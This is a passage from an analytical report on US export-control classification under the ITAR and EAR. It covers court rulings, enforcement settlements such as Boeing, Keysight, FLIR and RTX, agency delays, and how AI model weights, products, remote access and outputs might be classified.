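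BIS can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction. One of the rules behind these letters allows BIS to act on any item subject to the EAR, whatever its classification, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Even an EAR99 item can therefore need a license. A letter is fast because BIS doesn't have to amend a control list first. But it doesn't bind a competitor with an equivalent product, and it gives other companies no published standard to compare their own products with. The Commerce Department relied partly on the military-intelligence rule in June 2026, when it sent such a letter to the AI developer Anthropic.

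The State Department can use Category XXI of the Munitions List to control new military technology that meets the "critical advantage" test but matches no existing entry. An article stays in Category XXI until the department amends the appropriate category, and the regulation sets no deadline for doing so. A single determination may therefore keep a company's product under the ITAR indefinitely.

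The Commerce Department's equivalent is a series of temporary entries known as 0Y521, where the Y stands for the letter of the product group, such as D for software. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012). An item in the series needs a license for every country except Canada, and officials review each application individually. The Commerce Department adds an item with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. They must find either that the item "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or that foreign policy reasons justify control.

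"Significant" presumably sets a lower bar than the State Department's "critical," and "may provide" lowers it further. The Commerce wording also specifies that the advantage belongs to the United States, which the ITAR wording does not, so its purpose is to keep a lead. Keeping a lead is related to uplift but not the same. A technology might give the US military a large lead, but a rival that obtained a copy might be unable to exploit it for years because the rival lacks trained operators.

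### The 2020 control on geospatial software

BIS applied this test to AI software in January 2020. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), it created entry 0D521 for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite or aerial images and in "point clouds," which are three-dimensional maps made of measured points. The entry covers a program only if it does all of the following:

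1. It gives the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to serve as positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusts the positive examples to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used for images, to detect the object from the examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

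The control took effect the day BIS published it, and BIS asked for comments afterwards. The only exception to the license requirement was for certain exports by or to the US government.

For exporters, this worked as a control list should, because a programmer could check the four features. But the entry was very narrow. It would not cover a program with the same detection ability that ran from a command line, because that program would have no graphical interface, or one that learned from unadjusted images. Features like these describe how one generation of software worked, and a developer could change them without making the software less useful to an army.

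BIS did not explain how it had judged the advantage. In the published rule it repeated both alternatives in the legal test, so a reader can't tell whether officials relied on military advantage, foreign policy or both. It did not estimate how much faster or more accurately an analyst would find vehicles with the software, or compare the software with what foreign companies already sold. A developer of a slightly different program could use the rule to check whether that program was covered, but not to learn what would make officials cover its next product.

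Entries in the series last one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend them twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant group of countries. After that, an under secretary must find that a further extension is in the national interest. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the entry twice, to January 6, 2023.

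The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the software with that end date in June 2026, and the amendment history showed no later extension. Under the rules of the series, the software became EAR99 in January 2023 unless BIS moved it to another entry. The only other item in the table, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, has an end date in 2016. An exporter who overlooked the date column could easily think both controls were still in force.

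An expiry date makes sense for a control based on military advantage, because the advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. But the conditions for the first two extensions concerned diplomacy, and BIS did not have to show that the software still gave anyone a lead. The government also did not get the permanent, multilateral control it wanted within the three years. Mayer Brown still suggests that BIS could use the series for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it, which would let all developers know the thresholds. The suggestion has merit because a published entry would treat equivalent models alike, unlike letters to individual companies. Officials would still have to find parameters that track military advantage more closely than a graphical interface does.

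### What the courts will review

A company that disagrees with a ruling has little chance of getting a court to replace it. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles "in regulations." The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most of the Commerce Department's export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which agencies consult the public on new rules and people challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. That exemption is why FedEx had to rely on a "Hail Mary" lawsuit.

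The State Department regards its export rules as exempt too, under an exception for foreign affairs. In March 2025, it issued a notice applying the exception broadly to trade. In Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), a former official said the notice was unlikely to affect export controls immediately, since DDTC had long taken that position, and lawyers expected the courts to decide for themselves what counts as foreign affairs.

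After losing his appeals, Karn sued. He argued that Congress had shielded only the writing of the Munitions List from court review, not the later decision that an entry covers a particular diskette. Judge Charles Richey called this reading "strained and unreasonable." In his view, officials designate an item by describing its type in the regulations and then confirming, if an exporter asks, that the item fits. He warned that if courts reviewed the confirmation, every disappointed applicant could sue. Both sides agreed that courts could still hear constitutional claims, and Richey considered and rejected Karn's.

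No appeals court endorsed Richey's reading. By the time Karn's appeal came up, Commerce had taken over the licensing of nonmilitary encryption. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether it could review the claim, without deciding the constitutional questions. In a later filing in the case, the government acknowledged that no statute barred the claim any longer but argued that courts still could not review it.

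Twelve years later, in a criminal case, a different court agreed with Karn's reading of the statute. In 2007, Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a license. The Munitions List covered "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications." Before trial, a magistrate judge ordered the government to explain who had designated the scope, how and why (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2008). At trial, a DDTC official testified that the office had concluded that this model qualified, but he would not identify the specifications or explain the conclusion, and the prosecution never produced the decision. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury to accept the designation as a matter of law, and Pulungan received a 48-month sentence.

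In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that Congress had shielded from judicial review only what is "in regulations," and no regulation contained the conclusion about this model of riflescope. DDTC had told the manufacturer in 2003 that the list covered the scope, but the public did not learn of the ruling until the trial. Easterbrook compared keeping an unexplained ruling in a desk drawer until a prosecution to the tactics of totalitarian regimes. The government had to prove that the scope met military specifications, although it could use special procedures to protect classified details.

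These passages go further than the holding. The court reversed because prosecutors had not shown that Pulungan knew he needed a license. He thought he was evading an arms embargo on Indonesia, which the United States had lifted two years earlier. Since he would have won even if the scope was a defense article, other courts can treat the criticism of secret rulings as non-binding commentary. Lawyers at the time read the opinion cautiously, and Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (2009) concluded that it may have opened the door "a crack" to judicial review. Easterbrook also proposed that DDTC name in the regulation each scope it had tested and found to be covered. That would warn exporters, and the statute would then protect the designation from judicial review.

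*Wu* concerned the timing of a ruling. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought American electronics for customers in China, including several military entities, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*. In June 2006, they exported phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of radio waves. Commerce had classified the chips as dual-use in 2002. The next year, a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they belonged under the ITAR, but nobody published that advice. Eighteen months after the exports, DDTC ruled that one of the two models was on the Munitions List. It confirmed that the other was too only when the case was heading to trial. The trial judge told the jury not to question these determinations.

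The First Circuit threw out the two convictions for the phase shifters because the jury had to decide whether the list covered the chips at the time of export, which was an element of the crime. The judges declined to choose between Karn's reading of the statute and Richey's. They reasoned that even if Congress had barred courts from reviewing DDTC's rulings, officials could not use a ruling issued after the export to settle that a defendant had broken the law.

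The judges rejected the argument that the Munitions List was too vague to enforce. Wu had promoted himself as an expert in export compliance, suppliers had warned the company about the chips, and the defendants could have asked DDTC for a ruling before shipping. The disagreement between departments did not make the rule void either, since a clear rule can produce close calls. An exporter's failure to ask for a ruling thus counts against it. But an exporter that asks and gets an answer it thinks is wrong is in Karn's position, with less access to a court than a criminal defendant has.

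All the other convictions in *Wu* stood, including those for electronic converters on the Commerce Control List. The jury instruction on the converters had a similar flaw, but the judges found it harmless because nobody disputed the relevant facts. The entry covered converters rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, and the court could check that range in a manufacturer's data sheet. The entry for the phase shifters covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics and not in normal commercial use, and the two sides' experts could argue about whether the phase shifters met that description. By the time of the decision, the State Department had proposed replacing that entry with a list of specific items, apparently including phase shifters.

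## How well self-classification has worked for exporters

Nobody knows what share of exporters' classifications are correct. Companies don't report most of them and officials check few, so the evidence consists of settlements with companies whose mistakes were discovered, a detailed government audit from 2002, and scattered figures on delays. In most of the well-known cases, the costly mistake was misjudging whether the ITAR covered a product, rather than misreading a performance figure.

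### Boeing's gyro chip

The QRS-11 is a gyroscope on a chip, about an inch across, that senses how an aircraft is turning. Boeing's airliners carried it in a backup flight instrument, and the Maverick missile used it for guidance. The law firm Barnes Richardson explains in *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues* (2005) that the chip began as a commercial product and the military adopted it because it was cheap. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006), the State Department ruled in 1993 that the chip had "significant military utility," which put it on the Munitions List.

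Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing shipped 94 jets containing the chip to foreign customers without State Department licenses, 19 of them to China. The French company that made the instrument had apparently warned Boeing in 2000 that it needed a license. When the State Department told Boeing to stop, Boeing's lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction, and the deliveries continued. In September 2003, executives from China Southern Airlines came to Seattle to collect two 737s and learned that they couldn't have them without a presidential waiver, which President Bush signed at the last minute.

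Boeing argued that an enemy who wanted a $2,000 chip had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. In effect, Boeing was arguing about uplift, with the chip's other sources as the baseline. In early 2004 the government largely accepted Boeing's position. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), the chip on its own stayed on the Munitions List, but it moved to the Commerce Department's control once it was part of a civil aircraft's standby instrument.

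Boeing still had to pay $15 million in 2006, then the largest fine under the Arms Export Control Act. The new rule did not excuse earlier violations, and exporters had to disclose past unlicensed shipments to the State Department before they could ask Commerce for authorization. Barnes Richardson advised companies to obey an official's warning "no matter how ill-founded it seems," because neither a lawyer's advice nor a later change in the rules protects them from a civil penalty. In practice, a company can rely on its own classification only until the government objects.

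### Keysight's sales during a dispute

Keysight Technologies makes electronic test equipment. One of its programs simulates electronic warfare to test radar equipment. Keysight had classified the program as EAR99, and between 2015 and 2018 it sold full versions and offered trial versions for download from its website, according to the law firm Torres Law (2022).

Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*, another law firm's account, describes what happened. In November 2017, DDTC told Keysight that the ITAR might cover the program and recommended that it request a ruling. Keysight requested one in January 2018 but kept selling the program as EAR99 because it still believed its own classification was right. In April, DDTC ruled that the program was on the Munitions List because it was directly related to listed electronic warfare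 test sets. By then, Keysight had exported the program eight more times, to countries including China and Russia. It appealed the ruling and lost.

The ruling also exposed Keysight to penalties for earlier sales. DDTC alleged 24 violations going back to December 2015, all resulting from one classification. Fifteen involved China or Russia, and DDTC concluded that these had harmed national security. Keysight settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

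Miller & Chevalier report that in 2018 DDTC withdrew its statement that applicants must register and get approval before exporting a product under review. DDTC now "strongly" encourages them to treat the product as subject to the ITAR. If an applicant ignores this advice and DDTC rules that the product is subject to the ITAR, the agency may count the interim sales as an aggravating factor, as it did with Keysight. Keysight has since told customers that it is treating selected products as ITAR-controlled until it gets a ruling.

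### FLIR and the incomplete application

FLIR Systems made thermal cameras and the heat-sensing chips inside them. In 2013 it asked the State Department to rule that a new chip was not a defense article. The government had generally regarded chips of this type as military, and officials worried that someone would remove this one from a commercial product and put it in a weapon sight.

FLIR admitted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) that its answers to these concerns were inaccurate or incomplete. It had told officials that the chip used an encrypted "handshake" and would work only with FLIR's own camera electronics, so that by itself it would be "effectively useless." When the Defense Department asked for details, FLIR sent a white paper. When the bureau asked the company to verify the claim, a senior compliance representative confirmed it. But FLIR never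 developed a working version of the handshake.

FLIR had also described the chip as designed specifically for smartphones, with a "commercial-only focus," while internally planning to put cameras containing it into tiny reconnaissance drones. It took a prototype camera to a defense trade show in London while officials were still considering the request. Officials ruled in FLIR's favor in December 2013, and FLIR made its first sale of the cameras to a Norwegian defense customer for use in drones.

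Years later FLIR disclosed the misstatements, but in 2018 the government upheld the original ruling. BIS did not explain why. The chip's measurable features may have justified the ruling without the handshake, or officials may have been reluctant to reverse a decision that the company had relied on for five years. Officials had identified the right risk and asked about it repeatedly, but the settlement describes only written and oral assurances, not a demonstration on a working chip.

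Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006) describes a case similar to FLIR's, a $7 million settlement over allegations that Goodrich and L-3 Communications had omitted material facts from a request about a product containing the QRS-11.

A later case involving FLIR shows that a company can manipulate a number that a control depends on. A foreign-made product with controlled US parts generally falls outside the EAR if those parts make up no more than 25% of its value. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, issued in February 2026, the company admitted that in 2018 it had negotiated a "market collaboration fee" with a Chinese drone maker. The fee was designed in part to raise the price of a European-made drone camera so that its American content would fall below 25%. BIS treated this as evasion.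 The order also covers errors that look more like honest mistakes, such as valuing a camera without its attached lens.

### Pratt & Whitney Canada and the Z-10

In the early 2000s Pratt & Whitney Canada supplied engines for the Z-10, an attack helicopter under development in China. The company decided for itself that the engines were not defense articles, because they were identical to engines it was already selling for a civilian helicopter there. But an American sister company, Hamilton Sundstrand, had modified the engine-control software for the Z-10, which made the software a defense article even though the engines had not changed.

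The Justice Department concluded that Pratt & Whitney Canada had known from the start that the helicopter was military. The companies reported the exports only in 2006, after an investor group asked about them, and their disclosures contained false statements. In 2012 Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and it and its affiliates agreed to pay more than $75 million. A company may find reasons to adopt a classification that opens a large market, and comparing the engine alone gave this company a plausible reason.

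Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024) reports that the State Department also faulted the parent company, United Technologies, for failing to "establish jurisdiction" over its defense goods. In 2018 United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker that had the same problem, and in 2020 it merged with Raytheon to form RTX.

### Hundreds of violations at RTX

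In August 2024, RTX settled 750 alleged ITAR violations. According to RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, most of the matters it had disclosed arose from old jurisdiction and classification errors in companies it had acquired or merged with.

JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes how employees at Collins Aerospace (which includes the former Rockwell Collins) misapplied the "specially designed" test. They relied on a 2015 memorandum about possible commercial uses to release some radio circuit boards from control. Those uses never came about, but staff kept treating the boards as free of ITAR control and sent technical data about them to suppliers in China. Any test that depends on intentions has this weakness, because a genuine document can describe a plan that the company later drops.

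Employees also labeled about 45 kinds of printed wiring board EAR99 and bought them from Chinese manufacturers, which needed the technical data to make them. The boards went into the B-52 bomber, the F-16 fighter and the president's aircraft, among others. Customers sometimes didn't learn where the boards came from until years later. Misclassified data about military aircraft also reached Chinese nationals working at the company's sites in Iowa and Shanghai.

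These engineers worked for established defense contractors that had compliance departments and decades of experience with the ITAR. Radical Compliance reports that Raytheon, which made similar mistakes, had given too little guidance to the hardware engineers who classified its products. Technical knowledge of a product is therefore not enough to classify it correctly when the entry depends on a legal definition.

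### How the violations came to light

| Civil settlement | What it covered | Penalty | How the government learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2006 | 94 jets | $15 million | State Department became aware of the exports in 2003 |
| Keysight, 2021 | 24 alleged violations | $6.6 million, of which $2.5 million suspended | DDTC questioned the classification |
| FLIR, 2021 | 2 violations | $307,922 | Company disclosed it |
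| RTX, 2024 | 750 alleged violations | $200 million, of which $100 million suspended | Company disclosed them |
| Teledyne FLIR, 2026 | 19 violations | $1 million | Company disclosed at least most of them |

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to DDTC or BIS in a voluntary disclosure. Officials usually treat this as a reason for leniency, but they don't promise immunity. The State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024) confirms that RTX had voluntarily disclosed every alleged violation. Boeing paid $51 million in another 2024 case after making 24 disclosures, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. BIS acknowledged that FLIR had reported its own conduct but still called it "egregious."

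Penalties are usually well below the legal maximum. Miller & Chevalier calculate that Keysight could have faced a penalty of $28.7 million, so its settlement was 77% lower. RTX's penalty was about $267,000 per violation, including the suspended half, while the law allows roughly $1.2 million. FLIR's penalty for misleading several departments was less than today's maximum for a single EAR violation.

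However, the headline figure omits part of the cost. Under its agreement, RTX had to hire an outside compliance officer with access to its records and staff, and pay for an external audit. Keysight had to recheck the classification of all its products within 12 months, a review that can uncover further violations.

The State Department suspends part of a penalty on the condition that the company spends the money on compliance. It had already returned more than $9 million of Boeing's earlier fines for this purpose. The Seattle Times reported that the department imposed outside oversight in 2006 because the earlier approach hadn't worked. Raytheon had also received a charging letter about weak compliance in 2013, and United Technologies had received one in 2012. Large companies have repeated the same kinds of mistakes after paying penalties, which suggests that penalties of this size don't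 reliably fix a bad classification process.

The main limitation of this record is that it omits errors nobody detected. Even the RTX total may be too low. RTX lacked complete records of the violations because employees had believed that the EAR applied. In its charging letter, which Radical Compliance quotes, the State Department warned that the missing records could mean "additional undisclosed ITAR violations." A wrong classification can therefore leave a company without the records needed to identify the violations that followed.

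The number of cases also depends on whether people check for errors. Teledyne FLIR's valuation errors dated from at least 2013, and the company noticed them during a classification review in 2018. A company that never conducts such a review may have no recorded violations even if it has made similar errors. A fall in settlements could therefore mean that companies are classifying better or that fewer people are checking.

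Members of the public recently asked the State Department to let them use its ruling procedure to report products they believed companies were exporting illegally. In its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026), the department refused and directed them to its tip line. Manufacturers therefore still start the formal procedure in most cases, even though they have the most to lose from an unfavorable ruling.

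### When the agencies disagreed

Government rulings have also had problems. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both kinds of ruling. Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. It was supposed to consult the State and Defense Departments about items with military origins, but it did so for only 40 requests. For 12 of those, the departments agreed that the item belonged under the ITAR, and another 18 needed a full jurisdiction review.

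GAO found 253 more requests that seemed to meet Commerce's own criteria for consultation. In 212 of these cases, Commerce returned the request without classifying the item and told the company that the item was State-controlled or needed the State Department's review. But State never heard about these cases, and several of the companies then failed to register as makers of defense articles.

GAO identified several wrong classifications but did not estimate how common they were. For example, Commerce had told one company that it could export explosive detectors to most countries without a license. A competitor that was losing time getting State Department licenses for the same devices complained, and State ruled that they were defense articles. A senior State Department official said such mistakes could make it harder to punish the exporter, because it had followed the government's instructions.

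Commerce rejected the findings and denied that it had misclassified anything. Its officials argued that their reviewers had enough experience and that more consultation would slow them down. The reviewers were already taking a median of 39 days, though the rules gave them 14, and they met the deadline for only 13% of requests. The officials partly blamed the applicants, estimating that about 80% of requests required extra research.

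The State Department's jurisdiction rulings took longer, with a median of 118 days, and a quarter took more than 190. According to the audit, Commerce and Defense disagreed in 35% of the cases where both advised State. Companies ask mainly about doubtful products, so this rate doesn't apply to classification in general. But if two expert departments with access to the same application disagree on about a third of doubtful products, companies probably can't classify such products reliably either.

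State and Commerce disagreed about which space-related items Congress had moved to the Munitions List in 1999, so State put 33 requests for a decision on hold. While they waited, four companies that GAO talked to exported their products under State's rules and one exported under Commerce's.

### Delays since then

Rulings on jurisdiction appear to have become faster. Dave Glynn, an export lawyer at Holland & Hart, told a trade conference in 2024 that they typically take 45 to 55 business days, or 9 to 11 weeks. This is a practitioner's estimate rather than an audited median, but it is shorter than the 17 weeks that GAO found. The rules are also clearer in places, because the government has replaced some vague entries with specific ones. DDTC now posts its final determinations online, although Glynn warns that they contain too little detail to help other companies much.

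The State Department estimates that it will receive 300 requests a year, each taking four hours to prepare. By that estimate, the paperwork is a minor burden compared with the wait. During GAO's review period, the department issued about 220 rulings a year, while Commerce handled about 3,100 classification requests a year. Recent figures on how many requests Commerce handles, and how quickly, are hard to find.

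Better data exist for licenses. According to MarineLink, BIS considered 37,943 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and took an average of 38 days on each. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and published the results that April in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, twice the 90 days that the rules allow, and only 22% reported averages within the limit.

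The survey has serious limits, most of which CSIS acknowledges. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry. Trade associations with an interest in the subject distributed the survey, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The 2023 average covered all kinds of exports, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* reports similar complaints, but it also relies on only 31 companies, which have a stake in the matter.

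Even so, slow licensing gives a company less reason to look for a controlled entry, because finding one could mean waiting half a year for a license. One-fifth of the respondents told CSIS that they were restructuring their operations to avoid items under certain ECCNs. That is legal, and officials may even want it, but it shows how much a classification can affect a company. License backlogs may also delay classification rulings. In 2002 the same Commerce staff handled both, and they gave priority to licenses.

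One proposed remedy is to let AI do some of the classifying. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sample questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports that Claude combined a control list entry with a definition from elsewhere in the rules, converted units correctly, and recognized an Nvidia AI board from a picture. Claude also identified an ASML chipmaking machine even though the researcher had mistyped the machine's model name.

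IAPS called the results promising but preliminary, partly because the questions were easier than real applications. It did not measure an accuracy rate. One answer included the observation that the figures in the question matched the thresholds in a particular entry, a hint that might be missing from a manufacturer's long data sheet. IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot program with realistic documents and unusual products.

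IAPS also argues that having people review a model's classifications would save no labor, because checking a classification takes as much work as making one. This seems too pessimistic for some products, because an official can quickly check a match if the model cites an entry and the data that satisfy it. The argument is stronger for EAR99, where the official has to confirm that no other entry applies. It is also stronger for products whose status depends on their development history. The settlements suggest that these products involve the most expensive mistakes, and a model can't correct for a history that the company misstates.

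### When a company has reason to ask

A company in doubt can compare the expected cost of relying on its own classification with the cost of asking for a ruling. The comparison needs five quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that the product is controlled.
- $q$ is the probability that the government finds the error if the company wrongly treats a controlled product as uncontrolled.
- $F$ is the company's total loss if that happens, including penalties, legal fees and lost business.
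- $L$ is the loss from an adverse ruling, such as customers who won't wait for a license.
- $D$ is the cost of the delay while the company waits for an answer.

If the company doesn't ask, it loses $F$ only if the product is controlled and the government finds out, so its expected loss is $pqF$. If it asks and holds its shipments, it pays $D$ whatever the answer is, and loses $L$ if the product turns out to be controlled. Asking is cheaper when

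$$pqF > D + pL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p(qF - L) > D.$$

Take some invented figures. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that its product is controlled and a 30% chance that an error would come to light. It would lose $20 million if caught and $4 million from an adverse ruling. Then

$$0.2 \times (0.3 \times \$20\text{m} - \$4\text{m}) = 0.2 \times \$2\text{m} = \$0.4\text{m}.$$

Asking the government would save the company money if the delay cost less than $400,000. If each day of waiting costs $5,000 (also an invented figure), the wait would cost $315,000 to $385,000 at the speed Glynn describes, and the company should ask. At GAO's median of 118 days, the wait would cost $590,000, and the company would do better not to ask. Two companies told GAO that past delays had made them reluctant to ask again.

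Faster rulings help only if $qF$ is greater than $L$. In this example, if the chance of detection fell below 20%, the company would have no financial reason to ask for a ruling, even if the government answered instantly. Slower licensing would also remove the benefit of asking if it raised the loss from an adverse ruling from $4 million to $6 million. The government could offset weak detection with larger penalties, but its settlements have often been far below the maximum penalty.

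Companies can't calculate this precisely, because nobody knows $q$. GAO's audit gives a rough idea of $p$ for products that prompt a request. State assigned 36% of them to Commerce, so most of the rest presumably stayed under the ITAR, although some applicants were asking to remove products they already knew were on the list. The formula also ignores the harm a wrongly exported product could do to national security. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore ask less often than the public would want, and an AI developer judging its own model would have the same incentive.

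A company that has already started selling has more to lose by asking for a ruling. The ruling against Keysight affected its future sales and also turned more than two years of past exports into alleged violations. For a company in that position, $L$ includes the penalty for everything it has already shipped, so its financial reason to ask weakens as its sales grow. Leniency for voluntary disclosure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Asking costs least before the first export, when a wrong classification hasn't yet produced any violations.

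## What exactly would be classified in an AI model

Boeing's dispute with the government was partly about whether to classify a gyro chip by itself or as part of an aircraft instrument. AI developers have a harder version of that problem. Suppose an engineer in Jakarta asks a US company's chatbot how to reduce the noise in a radar receiver. The model stays in a data center in Virginia, and the engineer receives three paragraphs of text. If anything is exported, it could be the model's weights, the whole product, the engineer's access to it, or the text. Export law treats these differently, and the developer understands some of them much better than others.

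### The weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the code to run them and enough computers can use the model without the developer's permission. A developer that sends the weights to a customer abroad is plainly exporting them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them "the actual technology item itself." A developer may therefore make a deemed export when a foreign engineer on its staff works with the weights.

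That conclusion depends on treating weights as technology rather than software. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, and weights resemble object code in that people can't read them. In January 2025 BIS classified the weights of advanced models as technology by putting them in ECCN 4E091, where the E stands for technology. It has since withdrawn that entry, which was the clearest official statement on the question.

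Without 4E091, no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers the weights of general-purpose models. Most such weights are presumably EAR99, unless the developer designed the model for a listed item. A company can send EAR99 weights to most countries without a license, but BIS can still require one through an is-informed letter.

Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download are generally outside the EAR, however capable the model is. The EAR exclude "published" information and software, which is roughly anything the public can get and is free to pass on. The ITAR have a narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain." Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that this exclusion depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. A file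 on a public website may therefore be excluded from the EAR but not from the ITAR, which would matter if the file contained technical data about a weapon.

Of the four candidates, the weights are the easiest to classify by measurement, because they are a fixed file and the developer knows how many numbers it contains and how much computation went into training it. But the developer can't tell from those figures what the model can do. The engineers who made the VPN gateway could measure the speed that decided its tier, while an AI developer has to discover its model's abilities by testing, and users often find more after release.

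### The whole product

Besides the weights, the product that customers call a model includes hidden instructions, filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and software that lets the model work on a task for hours. Two products with the same weights can therefore differ greatly in how much they help a user.

US export law has no general entry for such products. An entry can cover one with a particular purpose, as the expired control on geospatial software did, and the ITAR can cover one that a company builds for a weapon. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name. A name is clear at first, but it becomes less clear as the product changes, and it doesn't help a competitor classify an equivalent product.

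BIS's encryption rules distinguish routine patches from changes that require a new classification request. Nobody has drawn that distinction for AI models. A developer can loosen a filter, add a tool or let the model reason for longer without changing the weights. Any of these changes could matter more to a military user than a new version number.

### Remote access

Most customers access a model without receiving a copy of it. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing suggest that providing such access is a service and not an export.

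The first dates from January 2009, when a company asked BIS five questions about renting out computing power, including whether the provider was the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines and whether it had to ask about customers' nationality. The lawyer DeButts (2014) summarizes the answer as saying that such services are not themselves subject to the EAR as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) points out that under this reasoning only the customer could be the exporter and get into trouble.

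BIS's index, *Advisory Opinions*, lists the second opinion as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports," dated January 11, 2011. *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), an analysis by the law firm Nixon Peabody, observed that the two opinions covered only a limited range of situations and left the user responsible for compliance.

In a third opinion, from 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered an online store whose customers used full-featured programs in the cloud without downloading them. DeButts read this opinion, together with the two earlier ones, as a full account of how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

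A chatbot is much like the online store of 2014. It is less like the rented computers of 2009, because the customers who rented them did their own calculations, while an AI developer's model writes the answer. A condition in the 2009 opinion could also matter, because an answer might itself contain controlled technology.

Commerce's June 2026 order, which applied to foreign nationals' access to the two models, is hard to reconcile with these opinions. Harvard Law Review argues that such access is not a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't either, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

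Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities by "distillation," which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS leaves object code out of its deemed export rule. That reply is good for foreign nationals inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export.

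The same essay suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software, since so many people had used its models. This seems less convincing, because the public could use the models but could not obtain them or pass them on.

Congress may settle the question through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licenses for it and impose penalties. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that someone would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. That condition concerns what people do with an item, so it is closer to military uplift than most export rules are, but it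 sets no baseline for measuring uplift.

The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. In late June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it and its Senate companion, S. 3519. The bill's sponsor, Lawler (2026), says in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* that existing controls on physical exports do not extend to using an item remotely, which does not help Commerce. But a congressman's statement about a bill does not bind a court, and Lawler was mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting AI chips.

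BIS has meanwhile restricted some remote access to chips without the new law. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data center that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. BIS can impose these restrictions because the chips have to be shipped. This method wouldn't cover the conversation with the engineer in Jakarta, because the model he uses runs on chips that never left Virginia.

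### Single outputs

An engineer who queries a model receives its answers, whatever happens to the model itself. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is for, such as designing, producing or operating a defense article, not by who or what wrote it. The EAR define technology in a similar way. A missile schematic generated by a chatbot can therefore be controlled just like one from a company's files.

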